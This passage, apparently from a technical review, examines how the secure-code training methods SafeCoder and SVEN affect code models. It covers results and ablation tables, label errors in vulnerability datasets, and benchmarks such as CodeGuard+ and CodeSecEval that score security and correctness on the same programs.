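For ordinary data, the three coding models trained on 33,000 programming tasks, and the three general-purpose models trained on 18,000 real conversations between users and commercial chatbots. The researchers duplicated security examples until every combination of flaw class and language had at least 20 or 40, so that rare flaws would not get lost in the mixture. The ordinary set was still five or twelve times as large as the security set. Each weight update used 16 examples, of which one to three on average were about security.

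SafeCoder used full fine-tuning for models with up to 3 billion parameters and LoRA for those with 7 billion, to save memory. The security set is small, so it added little to the compute needed for instruction tuning.

SafeCoder has no KL loss, so the unchanged parts of the fixes don't affect training. Instead, the ordinary examples are meant to preserve correctness by training the model throughout to answer everyday requests well. This should work well for tasks that resemble those examples, but it is a weaker safeguard for code that opens files, builds database commands or handles passwords, where the security losses change the model most.

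The design also restricts who can use the method, because someone who has downloaded a finished assistant would have to go back to its pretrained version and repeat the instruction tuning. He et al. leave repairing finished assistants to future work, along with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers.

### Results for six models

The security test had 60 scenarios. Eighteen came from SVEN, and He and colleagues adapted 42 new ones from examples in CodeQL's code repository, with at least one for every combination of class and language in the collected data. For each scenario, a model generated 100 programs at a temperature of 0.4, and CodeQL checked them as in the SVEN study.

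The researchers measured correctness with HumanEval and MBPP, a larger collection of basic Python problems. Each cell in the table below gives two percentages, first for instruction tuning alone and then for instruction tuning with SafeCoder.

| Model | Security rate | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@10 | MBPP pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9 → 92.1 | 20.4 → 19.4 | 33.9 → 30.3 | 24.2 → 24.2 |
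| StarCoder-3B | 68.3 → 93.0 | 30.7 → 28.0 | 50.7 → 50.3 | 31.9 → 31.9 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6 → 91.2 | 36.8 → 35.9 | 53.9 → 54.7 | 37.8 → 35.1 |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 69.9 → 90.9 | 48.3 → 46.1 | 73.9 → 71.8 | 32.0 → 37.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 59.2 → 89.2 | 13.3 → 11.8 | 28.0 → 25.7 | 19.5 → 19.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1 → 89.6 | 35.2 → 33.7 | 60.4 → 58.8 | 35.3 → 35.4 |

The security gains range from 21 to 30 points and average 26, equivalent to about 16 of the 60 scenarios changing from always insecure to always secure. The paper's headline figure of about 30% is closer to the gain over the pretrained models, because instruction tuning alone had already raised security rates by 3 to 10 points.

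Gains this large and consistent are very unlikely to be due to chance. The models came from several developers, and their security rates ended up within four percentage points of one another. But the test scenarios covered the same vulnerability classes and languages as the training data. On classes absent from training, only one of four models improved noticeably. Security also fell in a few of the scenarios that matched the training data.

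HumanEval pass@1 fell in every model, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. The average loss was 1.6 points, or about 6% of the problems the models had been solving. That is close to the 7% average for SVEN, although the models and baselines differed. Llama2-7B solved few problems to begin with, so its 1.5-point drop was a loss of about one correct solution in nine.

On MBPP, by contrast, two models had the same pass@1 with and without SafeCoder, two improved by 0.1 points, CodeLlama-7B lost 2.7 and Phi-2 gained 5.6. Tuning on conversations had lowered Phi-2's score from 40.3 to 32.0, and SafeCoder recovered part of that loss. Phi-2's gain is larger than any loss in the table, but it doesn't clearly show that security training helps. The additional code in the security data may have raised the score, or the run without SafeCoder may have scored unusually low.

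The researchers also gave the models two multiple-choice tests, MMLU for general knowledge and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. Scores rose or fell by at most 1.5 points on MMLU and 3 on TruthfulQA, so the models seem to have kept their knowledge outside programming.

### Whether the HumanEval losses are real

On HumanEval's 164 problems, a loss of 0.9 points is one or two problems, and a loss of 2.7 points is four or five. Wang (2025) shows in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that when two models each solve about half of the HumanEval problems, with one attempt per problem, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 6 points. The gap would have to be at least 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

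Comparing the two models problem by problem reduces the necessary gap to about 8 points, because similar models tend to fail on the same problems. Also averaging many attempts at each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons for any test of two models.

He et al. averaged several attempts, since StarCoder-1B's 20.4% would otherwise correspond to 33.5 solved problems, which is not a whole number. But they report no confidence intervals or per-problem results, so readers cannot run the paired test. Even with that test, a loss of one or two points would probably not be significant in a single model.

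The main table has one training run with SafeCoder and one without it for each model, so chance in training also affects the comparison. A different random seed would have put the examples in another order and produced a slightly different model. Having each model attempt the problems more times does not remove that variation. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found more significant differences than chance would predict on one test and fewer on another, so there is no standard correction to apply. The SafeCoder study used five training seeds only in a side experiment on duplicating rare examples, which measured security.

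The six models together are more informative. If SafeCoder had no effect and each model were equally likely to gain or lose, the probability that all six would lose would be 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. The probability that all six would either gain or lose together would be twice that, about 3.1%.

This calculation wrongly treats the six models as independent trials. All six were trained on the same fixes and tested on the same problems, and CodeLlama is a further-trained version of Llama2. If HumanEval happens to contain several problems that SafeCoder makes harder, every model would lose points on them, and another set of problems might show no loss. The MBPP results are consistent with this.

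SafeCoder probably lowered these models' HumanEval scores by a point or two. Pass@10 also fell in five of the six models, and the average drop across all six was 1.5 points. Given both tests, a much larger loss on short Python exercises is unlikely.

### Removing the masks and the unlikelihood loss

He and colleagues retrained StarCoder-1B and Phi-2 without some parts of the method. For comparison, the table includes instruction tuning without any security data.

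| Training | StarCoder-1B security | StarCoder-1B pass@1 | Phi-2 security | Phi-2 pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning alone | 62.9 | 20.4 | 69.9 | 48.3 |
| SafeCoder without masks | 79.9 | 20.1 | 80.3 | 47.1 |
| SafeCoder without unlikelihood loss | 87.0 | 19.3 | 79.0 | 46.7 |
| Full SafeCoder | 92.1 | 19.4 | 90.9 | 46.1 |

Without the masks, the security rate fell by 12.2 points in StarCoder-1B and 10.6 in Phi-2. The loss formulas suggest a reason. Every token before the first change has the same context in both versions of a program, so without masks the likelihood loss raises its probability p while the unlikelihood loss lowers it. Their sum, −log p − log(1 − p), is smallest at p = 0.5. Training would therefore push the model towards giving each of these tokens a probability of 0.5, even in code such as `key = RSA.generate(bits=`, which has nothing to do with the flaw,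 and only the ordinary examples would counteract this.

SVEN's version of this test removed the KL loss along with the masks. SafeCoder has no KL loss, so its result is clearer evidence that training should concentrate on the changed code, at least when using both of SafeCoder's losses.

Surprisingly, HumanEval scores were slightly higher without the masks. The differences are well within chance, but they suggest that HumanEval is not very sensitive to changes in how a model writes security-related code. A model could become less likely to produce harmless tokens that appear in the fixes and still solve ordinary exercises, because thousands of ordinary examples preserve that ability.

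Removing the unlikelihood loss lowered security by 5.1 points in StarCoder-1B and 11.9 points in Phi-2. Training on the fixed versions alone therefore gives a substantial part of the benefit, and training against the vulnerable versions adds to it. Two models are too few to explain why the effect was larger in Phi-2. The unlikelihood loss did not visibly reduce correctness. Without it, pass@1 was 0.1 points lower in StarCoder-1B and 0.6 points higher in Phi-2.

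In these runs, every version trained on security data scored lower on HumanEval than instruction tuning alone, including the versions trained only on SVEN's pairs, which scored 19.2 and 44.6. This makes it less likely that the loss in these two models came from an unlucky SafeCoder training run. An unusually good baseline run could still explain the loss, because all versions of a model are compared with the same baseline.

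### SVEN's objective on the same data

He and colleagues then asked whether SVEN's way of protecting correctness would have worked as well. They used the same fixes and the same two models but had to adapt SVEN considerably. Instead of training prefixes, they took a model that had already gone through ordinary instruction tuning and fine-tuned all its weights on the security data. They also replaced the contrastive loss with SafeCoder's unlikelihood loss:

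total loss = likelihood loss + unlikelihood loss + KL weight × KL loss

Here the KL loss compares the model with its instruction-tuned starting point. The researchers tried eight weights for this loss, doubling from 0.2 to 25.6. Weights that made the model more secure tended to lower its HumanEval score, the same tradeoff He and Vechev had found. SafeCoder did well on both measures and has no such weight to tune.

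They attribute the difference to conflicting objectives in SVEN, where one part of the loss changes the model and another limits how much it changes. A difference in data may matter just as much. The adapted SVEN was trained only on security fixes, and its KL loss protected the model's predictions only on that code. SafeCoder was trained on tens of thousands of ordinary requests along with the fixes in the same run, and many of those requests resemble HumanEval problems more than any security fix does. Adding them to SVEN's training would separate the two explanations, but the study does not include that experiment.

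The comparison also does not show that SafeCoder avoids the tradeoff between security and correctness. It included eight versions of each model for SVEN, made by varying the KL weight, but only one for SafeCoder. SafeCoder's equivalent of the weight is the proportion of security examples in the mixture. A higher proportion might improve security further but reduce correctness, and a lower one might recover the point or two lost on HumanEval. Still, for these two models, mixing in ordinary data gave a better compromise than a KL loss on the fixes.

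### How free the security was

He and colleagues use "security-for-free" to mean a large gain in security with a negligible sacrifice in usefulness. This is a fair description for short programming exercises and general knowledge, if a loss of one or two points on HumanEval counts as negligible. Many developers would accept that loss for a 26-point gain in security. But "free" is too strong, because the tests are not sensitive enough to rule out a small loss.

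The larger gap in the evidence is that the security scenarios, like those in the SVEN study, have no functional tests. A model that answered risky requests with harmless but useless programs would still score well on security.

Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEval*, ran their joint test of correctness and security on the CodeLlama-7B model that the SafeCoder team had released. Its programs were correct in 15.4% of attempts, compared with 30.8% for the pretrained model, and both correct and secure in 7.4%, compared with 13.8%. They suggest that the model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive operations altogether. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) examined 20 cases in which a working program had stopped working after SafeCoder training. In 60% of them, the trained model had left out the code that contained the vulnerability. Some of that behaviour could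 come from the collected fixes, since deleting vulnerable code can pass CodeQL's before-and-after check just as repairing it can.

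## Experiments that vary the number and quality of the fixes

Three experiments with more fixes had mixed results, and each changed something besides the number of fixes. SVEN did worse on both security and correctness when He and Vechev replaced their 803 hand-checked pairs with 15,207 unchecked ones. SafeCoder's models became much more secure when the researchers added 465 pairs to those 803. A third group trained on 4,900 commits and gained about six points at best.

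### 15,207 unchecked pairs

He and Vechev built the larger set from the same three public collections, taking every function that the commits had changed. It included all 803 checked pairs, about 5% of the total. They trained a prefix for CodeGen-2.7B with the same settings as before, which took about 19 times as long. The resulting model was less secure than SVEN and solved fewer HumanEval problems. They conclude that quality should take priority over quantity.

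SVEN's training method probably makes bad pairs especially harmful. The token mask marks whatever a commit changed. If the commit only renamed a directory, training makes the model more likely to write the new name and less likely to write the old one when it uses the secure prefix. If the commit reorganised a function, training changes the model's predictions on ordinary code. The KL loss, which should preserve those predictions, skips marked tokens. This would explain why both scores fell, but the study did not test this explanation.

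The extra training could also be responsible. Because the settings were the same, 19 times the data meant about 19 times as many updates to the prefix, under loss weights chosen for the small set. Even clean pairs might have pushed the model's behavior too far from the original. Training on 803 pairs drawn at random from the larger set could have separated the two explanations, but the researchers report no such run. The result still gives developers a reason not to train SVEN on every function in a public collection of fixes.

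### How many labels are wrong

Such collections usually assume that every function changed by a security fix was vulnerable before it. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a counterexample from zstd, a compression library. One fix changed four functions, and Big-Vul labels all four as vulnerable. Only one contained the flaw, a missing check for space in the output buffer. The changes to the other three just added debugging messages, so three of the four training pairs would teach a model to add logging rather than to fix a vulnerability.

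*DiverseVul* (2023) found three kinds of labelling error. Sometimes the flaw is spread over several functions. Sometimes a harmless function had to change to fit the fix, for example because a call needed a new parameter. Sometimes the change had nothing to do with the flaw. Functions of this last kind made up between 17.4% and 50% of those labelled vulnerable in the four datasets the paper examined.

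Estimates of label accuracy depend on the standard. For Big-Vul, which supplied fixes to both SVEN and the 4,900-commit study, four audits gave these results:

| Audit | How the researchers checked | Labels they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| *DiverseVul* | by hand | 25% |
| *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* | by hand, 100 functions | 39% |
| Zhang and Chen | by running the code, all 10,900 functions | 40.5% |
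| *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* | by hand, 70 functions | 54.3% |

The highest figure comes from *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023), which accepted a label if the function was relevant to the reported vulnerability. By contrast, the reviewers in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) required the function itself to be vulnerable.

Zhang and Chen used an AI agent to rebuild the historical programs and try to trigger each flaw before and after its fix. The agent rejected 43.4% of the Big-Vul labels, confirmed others, and could not settle the rest. Two reviewers checked a sample of the Big-Vul decisions without knowing what the agent had decided, and they agreed with 92% of its confirmations and 99% of its rejections.

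SVEN's labels are much more accurate. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, sampled 50 of its vulnerable functions and found 94% correctly labelled. They report 47.8% for CrossVul, another of SVEN's sources. Even if only a quarter of the labels in the unchecked set were right, it contained about 3,800 vulnerable functions, nearly five times as many as SVEN, so a lack of good examples can't explain why it did worse.

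A correct label does not guarantee a useful fix pair, either. Zhang and Chen count a function as correctly labelled if it contains a real flaw, even when the commit failed to remove it. Other commits, such as the YARA commit that He and Vechev describe, remove the flaw but also reorganise the function. The share of pairs fit for training may therefore be lower than these accuracy figures.

Apart from SVEN's comparison, there is little direct evidence on how cleaner labels affect a code generator. Zhang and Chen retrained five vulnerability detectors, models that classify functions as vulnerable or not, on corrected labels. Four of the five improved on the corrected Big-Vul test. But when they removed the relabelled functions from the test, four of the five did worse than the versions trained on the original labels. *Taught by the Flawed* (2025) compared two small code generators, one trained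 on a full dataset and one on a version filtered for security. The model trained on the filtered data wrote slightly more secure code, but the test had only five prompts and most of both models' output was incorrect.

### Extra pairs for new languages and classes

For SafeCoder, He and colleagues retrained the models without the pairs they had collected, leaving only SVEN's. The security rate fell from 92.1% to 74.1% for StarCoder-1B and from 90.9% to 69.2% for Phi-2. Phi-2 had scored 69.9% after ordinary instruction tuning with no security data, so SVEN's pairs alone gave it no measurable benefit on this test.

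This comparison changed the coverage of the training data as well as its size. SVEN's pairs cover nine vulnerability classes in Python and C/C++, while 42 of the 60 test scenarios were designed to match the classes and languages in the collected set. In eight Python scenarios from SVEN's own test, StarCoder-1B's security rate was at least 90% with or without the collected pairs. The collected pairs raised its rate from 1% to 100% in a JavaScript cross-site scripting scenario and from 0% to 100% in a Java path traversal scenario. Across the 42 new scenarios, its average rose from about 67% to 89%.

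So the extra pairs helped mainly by adding vulnerability classes and languages that SVEN's original set did not cover. The experiment does not show how much another 465 fixes for the original classes and languages would have helped. The extra data also did not help in every case. For a database query in Go, StarCoder-1B's security rate fell from 100% to 5%, even though the collected set included eight SQL injection fixes in Go.

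In a separate SafeCoder experiment, the researchers varied how often they duplicated rare fixes, without adding new ones. They trained StarCoder-1B five times at each value of k, the minimum number of examples for each combination of class and language. As k rose from 1 to 20, the average security rate increased and the five runs became more alike. Raising k beyond 20 helped little. Repeating rare fixes more often may therefore meet some of the apparent need for more data. The researchers did not measure correctness, so repetition may have reduced it without their noticing.

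### 4,900 commits with ordinary fine-tuning

*An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest of these collections. Its commits come from Big-Vul, CVEfixes and a set of Android fixes, and they changed 14,622 C and C++ files in 580 projects. Members of the group had already trained GPT-J on 4,900 fix commits. The new study used the 7-billion-parameter versions of CodeGen2 and CodeLlama, and also varied the training method and the form of the data.

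Li and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on the repaired code, without SVEN's token masks or a penalty for the vulnerable versions. They trained each model with LoRA and with IA3, a method that adjusts even fewer parameters. The test had 26 scenarios in C and 26 in C++, mostly adapted from Pearce and colleagues' Copilot study. Each model wrote 30 programs per scenario, and CodeQL checked those that compiled.

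They also varied how much code around each fix went into the training data. They made four datasets from the same commits: whole files, the functions containing changed lines, the nearest enclosing blocks, and the changed lines alone. Training CodeGen2 on blocks gave the best result in C, raising its security rate from 56.0% to 62.4%. Training CodeLlama on functions gave the best result in C++, raising its rate from 59.7% to 65.1%. Both used LoRA. Each result is the best of eight trained versions of that model, so luck probably contributed. With 26 scenarios per language, a single scenario can move the rate by almost four points.

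The averages are less encouraging. This table pools the two models, the two training methods and the two languages:

| Training data | Compiled | Secure, of those that compiled | Compiled and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 87.2% | 59.5% | 51.9% |
| Whole files | 83.9% | 60.0% | 50.3% |
| Functions | 80.9% | 61.0% | 49.4% |
| Blocks | 83.3% | 61.7% | 51.4% |
| Changed lines | 81.2% | 59.7% | 48.5% |

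Every kind of training data raised the average security rate slightly but also made more programs fail to compile, so the share of attempts that produced a secure, compiling program did not rise. Even in the best C++ result, where CodeLlama's security rate rose by 5.4 points, the number of secure programs fell from 384 to 343 because 116 fewer programs compiled. The best C result improved on both measures, with secure programs rising from 403 to 444.

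The most common compilation error was an undeclared identifier, a name the program uses without defining it. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned patterns from the training data that don't carry over to other code. He and Vechev had removed project-specific fixes, such as the one from tcpdump, to avoid this problem.

Blocks and functions worked better than whole files, perhaps because they contain less irrelevant code. Changed lines alone did poorly. The line dataset leaves out the surrounding code, so the model has no context for when a check is needed. This result is not evidence against SVEN's token masks, because with a mask the model still gets the whole function as input and learns only from the changed tokens.

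Li and colleagues tested correctness on HumanEval-CPP, a C++ version of HumanEval, and concluded that the training did not reduce it. This is reasonable for CodeLlama, whose pass@1 was 11.95% before training and 11.83% for the version with the best C++ security rate. Another version reached 13.96%. But CodeGen2's pass@1 fell by about a quarter, from 9.93% to 7.32%, for the version with the best C security rate.

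The researchers base their conclusion partly on a Fisher exact test for each of the 164 problems, comparing ten programs from the original model with ten from the trained one. The test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if training had no effect. If the original model solves a problem in five attempts and the trained model in none, that probability is 3.3%, just under the usual 5% threshold. If the original model solves it in four and the trained model still in none, the probability is 8.7%. These models succeed about once in ten attempts on average, so a problem-by-problem test would miss most of a real decline. A paired comparison across all 164 problems would be more sensitive.

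### What happens as the dataset grows

Li and colleagues also measured the effect of dataset size, using only fixes for CWE-119, a general class of memory errors. They removed some files with irrelevant changes, which left 507 commits, and trained on 100, 200 and so on up to the full set. Each larger set contained the smaller ones. The test had three scenarios per language, so each security rate comes from at most 90 programs. Averaged over both models, both methods and both languages, the rates were:

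| Commits | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 507 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average security rate | 70.1% | 71.3% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 73.1% | 71.2% |

Five of the eight combinations of model, method and language did better with the full set of commits than with 100, and three did worse. The researchers highlight CodeGen2 with LoRA in C, which rose from 62.5% with 100 commits to 79.2% with all of them. In C++, the same model and method fell from 81.2% to 62.5%.

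The last step, from 500 commits to 507, shows how noisy these rates are. It should make almost no difference, yet it changed the individual rates by eight points on average and raised one by 17.5. The average difference between 100 commits and the full set is only about one point. This experiment therefore gives no good evidence that more fixes improved security. It also has no untrained model for comparison on these scenarios, so most of the benefit could have come from the first 100 commits.

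A newer experiment shows more clearly how results change with the amount of training data, though it used a different kind of data. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 1,327 programming tasks with solutions and security reasoning written by another model. It repeated the training on random subsets and tested the models on CWEval. Training on the full set raised secure-pass@1 for QwQ 32B, an open-weight reasoning model, from 48.2% to 62.2%. Training on 437 examples gave almost 10 of those 14 points.

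The same 437 examples also accounted for nearly all the loss of correctness. On LiveCodeBench, a set of general programming problems, the score fell from about 60% to 52% and then stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew. Training on less data would have made the model somewhat less secure without avoiding most of the loss of correctness.

Wang and colleagues also compared three datasets of equal size. Tasks with a possible security flaw raised secure-pass@1 by 14.0 points, other practical programming tasks raised it by 7.6, and competition-style problems lowered it by 2.3. These differences are larger than the gain of about four points from tripling the number of examples. Vulnerability fixes may have a different effect, since they contain no written reasoning about security.

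### Why the larger sets of fixes did not do better

SVEN's large gain and Li and colleagues' small one might suggest that a few good fixes are better than thousands of poor ones. Label noise is a plausible reason, because Li and colleagues took many of their fixes from collections in which about half or more of the labels are wrong. But their training method should have limited the damage, so that wrong labels mostly diluted the useful examples. A mislabeled harmless function is still ordinary code, and their models weren't trained to avoid its earlier version, whereas SVEN's secure prefix would have been.

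The lack of masks and of a penalty for vulnerable code may also help explain why Li and colleagues' security gains were smaller than SafeCoder's. Without masks, SafeCoder's gains over ordinary instruction tuning were still 17 points for StarCoder-1B and 10 for Phi-2. Without the penalty, they were 24 and 9. All four gains are larger than Li and colleagues' best result, so neither omission is likely to explain the whole difference alone. The SafeCoder paper does not report a run without both.

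The tests also differed. More than half of SVEN's gain for CodeGen-2.7B came from four Python scenarios, but Li and colleagues tested only C and C++. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8, while SVEN's main test used 0.4, and SVEN's secure prefix had worked better at lower temperatures. The models, vulnerability classes and training methods were different too, so comparing the two studies cannot show how much each factor contributed.

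The comparisons within each study are more informative. SVEN's comparison kept the model and losses fixed but changed both the quality of the data and the amount of training. SafeCoder's changed both coverage and size. Li and colleagues' four datasets isolate the effect of surrounding code, but their size experiment is too noisy to support a conclusion. Careful selection seems to matter for SVEN, and broad coverage for SafeCoder, but there is still no evidence that a small set is better than a large one of the same quality.

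To test the effect of dataset size, researchers would have to vary the number of clean fixes while keeping the vulnerability classes, the method and the number of training updates the same. Such a test used to require years of manual checking. Zhang and Chen have now released 15,890 distinct C and C++ functions with confirmed flaws, about twenty times as many as SVEN has in all its languages. Checking the labels in the three datasets they audited cost about $60,000, or less than $2 per function. Before training on these functions, researchers would still need to check that each commit removed the flaw and changed little else.

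## Tests that score security and correctness on the same program

The SVEN, SafeCoder and 4,900-commit studies do not show how many of their secure programs worked, and broken programs often pass a security check. For example, a function that never contacts the database cannot contain SQL injection. Since 2024, several groups have tested SVEN and SafeCoder for security and correctness on the same programs. The gains were much smaller than in the original studies, and several trained models wrote fewer usable programs than their untrained versions.

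### What separate scores hide

Suppose a model writes 100 valid programs before training on fixes and 100 afterwards, for the same prompts, with these invented results:

| | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Secure and correct | 23 | 24 |
| Secure but not correct | 37 | 56 |
| Correct but not secure | 27 | 16 |
| Neither | 13 | 4 |
| **Security rate** | 60% | 80% |
| **pass@1** | 50% | 40% |
| **secure-pass@1** | 23% | 24% |
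| **secure@1-pass** | 46% | 60% |

The security rate rises by 20 points, but 19 of the 20 additional secure programs do not work. Secure-pass@1, the share of all programs that are both correct and secure, rises by one point.

Secure@1-pass is the share of correct programs that are also secure, here 23 of 50 before training and 24 of 40 after it. For a programmer who runs the functional tests and throws away whatever fails, the tuned model is safer, though it needs 2.5 attempts on average to produce a working program instead of 2. But the measure can also rise when a model writes fewer working programs and hardly any more that are both working and secure. In the example, it rose mainly because there were 11 fewer working but insecure programs, while only one more program was both working and secure.

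Separate security and correctness scores on the same programs would limit the possible share of programs that are both secure and correct. That share is at most the lower score and at least the sum of the two scores minus 100%. It is between 10% and 50% for the untuned model and between 20% and 40% for the tuned one. These ranges overlap, so the two scores alone don't show which model is better. The limits don't apply when the scores come from different prompts, as in the original studies.

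Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, introduced both joint measures. They follow the pattern of pass@k. If a model writes n programs for a prompt, of which p pass the functional tests and s pass both the functional tests and the security check, then

secure-pass@k = 1 − C(n−s, k) / C(n, k)

secure@k-pass = 1 − C(p−s, k) / C(p, k)

With k = 1, these reduce to s/n and s/p. The benchmark score for each is the average over all prompts, and a prompt with no working program counts as zero in both.

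Both measures also count every program a model writes, whereas SVEN's security rate counts duplicates only once. Fu and colleagues give the example of a model that writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once. SVEN's measure would give that model a security rate of 50%, although a developer would get a secure program only once in ten attempts.

### SVEN on CodeGuard+

To use these measures, Fu and colleagues built CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 prompts in Python and C/C++ that covers 34 vulnerability classes. They adapted 31 prompts from Pearce and colleagues' Copilot scenarios and 60 from SecurityEval, another collection of risky coding tasks, and wrote unit tests for each one.

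Many of the original prompts were too vague to test. One described a web function that would look for an email address in a database and "unsubscribe" it, but didn't define "unsubscribe". The new version specifies that the function should delete the address from a table of users. It also switches to SQLite, which keeps a database in a single file, so the test can create a small database, call the function and check that the address is gone. Other tests compare the program's printed output with the right answer, or check that it called a suitable function with the right arguments.

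An insecure program can pass these unit tests. To check security, the researchers ran CodeQL and a second static analyser, Sonar, and accepted a program only if neither flagged it.

They then compared CodeGen-2.7B with and without the secure prefix that He and Vechev had released. Each model wrote ten programs per prompt with each of ten random seeds. They picked tokens in two ways. Nucleus sampling, which the SVEN study used, draws each token from the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds a threshold such as 95%. Beam sampling extends several partial programs at once and favours the more probable ones.

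| Model and sampling | Security rate | pass@1 | secure@1-pass | secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B, nucleus | 53.65 | 49.89 | 40.86 | 26.07 |
| with SVEN, nucleus | 71.91 | 42.95 | 51.80 | 29.14 |
| CodeGen-2.7B, beam | 54.08 | 61.35 | 37.26 | 33.77 |
| with SVEN, beam | 67.42 | 55.24 | 40.84 | 36.30 |

With nucleus sampling, SVEN raised the security rate by 18.26 points but lowered pass@1 by 6.94, so secure-pass@1 rose by only 3.07. Switching the untuned model from nucleus to beam sampling raised secure-pass@1 by 7.70 points, about two and a half times as much as SVEN did.

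The gain of 3.07 points is larger than the sampling noise, since each score's 95% confidence interval is about ±0.8 points. But those intervals cover only repeated sampling on the same 91 prompts. The gain is equivalent to fewer than three prompts changing from never to always producing a correct and secure program, so a different set of prompts could easily give a larger gain or none.

With SVEN's prefix, CodeGen wrote fewer working programs, but a larger share of them were secure. Across all the programs written with nucleus sampling, about 52% of the correct ones were secure without the prefix and 68% with it. The published secure@1-pass scores are lower, at least partly because prompts with no working program count as zero.

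The test was also harder for SVEN than its original evaluation, because 58 of the 91 prompts belong to vulnerability classes that its training data did not include. But the classes missing from training do not explain all of the disappointing result. On 11 of the 33 prompts from SVEN's nine training classes, its security rate matched or exceeded CodeGen's, but its secure-pass@1 was lower. On one of these, a prompt for a web page that greets a visitor by name, SVEN raised the security rate from 22.8% to 100%, while secure-pass@1 fell from 18% to 4%.

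The largest drop, 74 points, came on the unsubscribe prompt. In one program for it, the model with SVEN's prefix connected to the database and then wrote this query:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT?", (email,))
```

The query passes the email address as a separate parameter, so an attacker cannot inject a command. But the query names no table and deletes nothing. SVEN's training data has more fixes for SQL injection than for any other class of vulnerability, and many of them replace concatenated text with a placeholder. Training on the changed tokens may have made the placeholder so probable that the model wrote it before finishing the rest of the query. When another prompt asked for a function that checks whether a web address responds, the model wrote only comments. Neither program contains a flaw that an analyser could detect.

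### The CodeSecEval audit

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) report far lower joint scores in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* They tested the original researchers' released SVEN prefixes and SafeCoder version of CodeLlama-7B on CodeSecEval, a set of 180 Python tasks covering 44 types of vulnerability. Each task's unit tests check that the program works and that the flaw is absent.

SVEN and SafeCoder each made ten attempts at each of the 67 code-completion tasks, or 670 attempts per method. The percentages below are shares of all 670 attempts, so attempts that produced no program count as failures.

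| Result | SVEN | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Passed the unit tests (secure and functional) | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| Ran but failed a security or functional check | 27.6% | 33.4% |
| Did not run properly | 46.0% | 37.0% |
| No program | 20.6% | 26.6% |

CodeQL passed 11 times as many of SVEN's programs as the unit tests did, and 22 times as many of SafeCoder's. Tessa and colleagues conclude that the security methods "systematically compromise functionality", but their experiment cannot support that conclusion because they never ran CodeGen or CodeLlama on these tasks without the security training. Untuned CodeGen fails most of HumanEval's short exercises and would probably fail most of the CodeSecEval tasks too. Without its score, we can't tell how many of SVEN's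 failures came from its prefix.

The audit is better evidence about CodeQL. Its abstract describes 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs as non-functional, a range that includes a third method, PromSec, which rewrites prompts. But those percentages are shares of all expected outputs, not just the "secure" ones. We can roughly correct for this using the table. For SVEN, 79.4% of attempts produced a program, 66.3% produced one that passed CodeQL, and 46.0% produced one that did not run properly. So between 32.9% and 46.0% of attempts produced a program that passed CodeQL but did not run properly, which is 50% to 69% of the SVEN programs that passed. For SafeCoder the range is 44% to 57%.

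Another set of figures in the audit contains an error. To count towards the "consensus" rate, a program must satisfy CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the unit tests, so this rate cannot be higher than the unit-test rate. Yet the published consensus rates are 7.0% for SVEN and 10.2% for SafeCoder, compared with unit-test rates of 5.8% and 3.0%. The consensus rates are almost identical to the shares of programs that GPT-4o alone classified as secure, and the same match appears for both methods in two further rounds with altered prompts. They probably reflect GPT-4o's classifications without the unit tests.

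The unit tests also have problems. Tessa and colleagues print one in full, for a function that reads a login token from a web request. The prompt tells the model to decode the token and load it with the unsafe `pickle` library, but the test sends a token in JSON format, which `pickle` cannot read. To pass, the model has to disregard the instruction, guess the new format and return one particular field of the token. SVEN and SafeCoder both failed. A competent programmer who reasonably avoided `pickle` could still fail this test. If other tasks are similar, part of the very low score is due to the tests.

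The result also has some smaller limitations. SafeCoder's 3.0% is only about 20 programs, which could all have come from two tasks, so it is weak evidence for ranking the two methods. SVEN could generate at most 300 new tokens per program and SafeCoder 256, which may have cut off longer answers. All the tasks are in Python, so the audit doesn't test for the memory errors in C that make up much of SVEN's training data.

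Tessa and colleagues also found that rewording the prompts lowers both methods' security rates. In He and Vechev's own experiment, however, SVEN's rate stayed at 100% across 17 versions of one SQL injection scenario.

*Toward Secure Code Generation* describes a later, larger version of CodeSecEval, with 255 Python tasks in 77 vulnerability classes and separate tests for correctness and security. Separate tests would show whether a failed program was insecure or only incorrect, which the combined tests in the audit could not show.

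### Re-tests that include the untuned models

In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) made the comparison missing from the audit. They applied SVEN and SafeCoder to five open-weight models and tested each modified model and its base model on two large sets of Python tasks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 general programming tasks with unit tests. SecCodePLT has 1,201 security-related tasks with reference solutions, but the researchers had to produce their own tests for it, so they asked a language model for test inputs, ran the reference solutions on them and recorded the outputs as the right answers.

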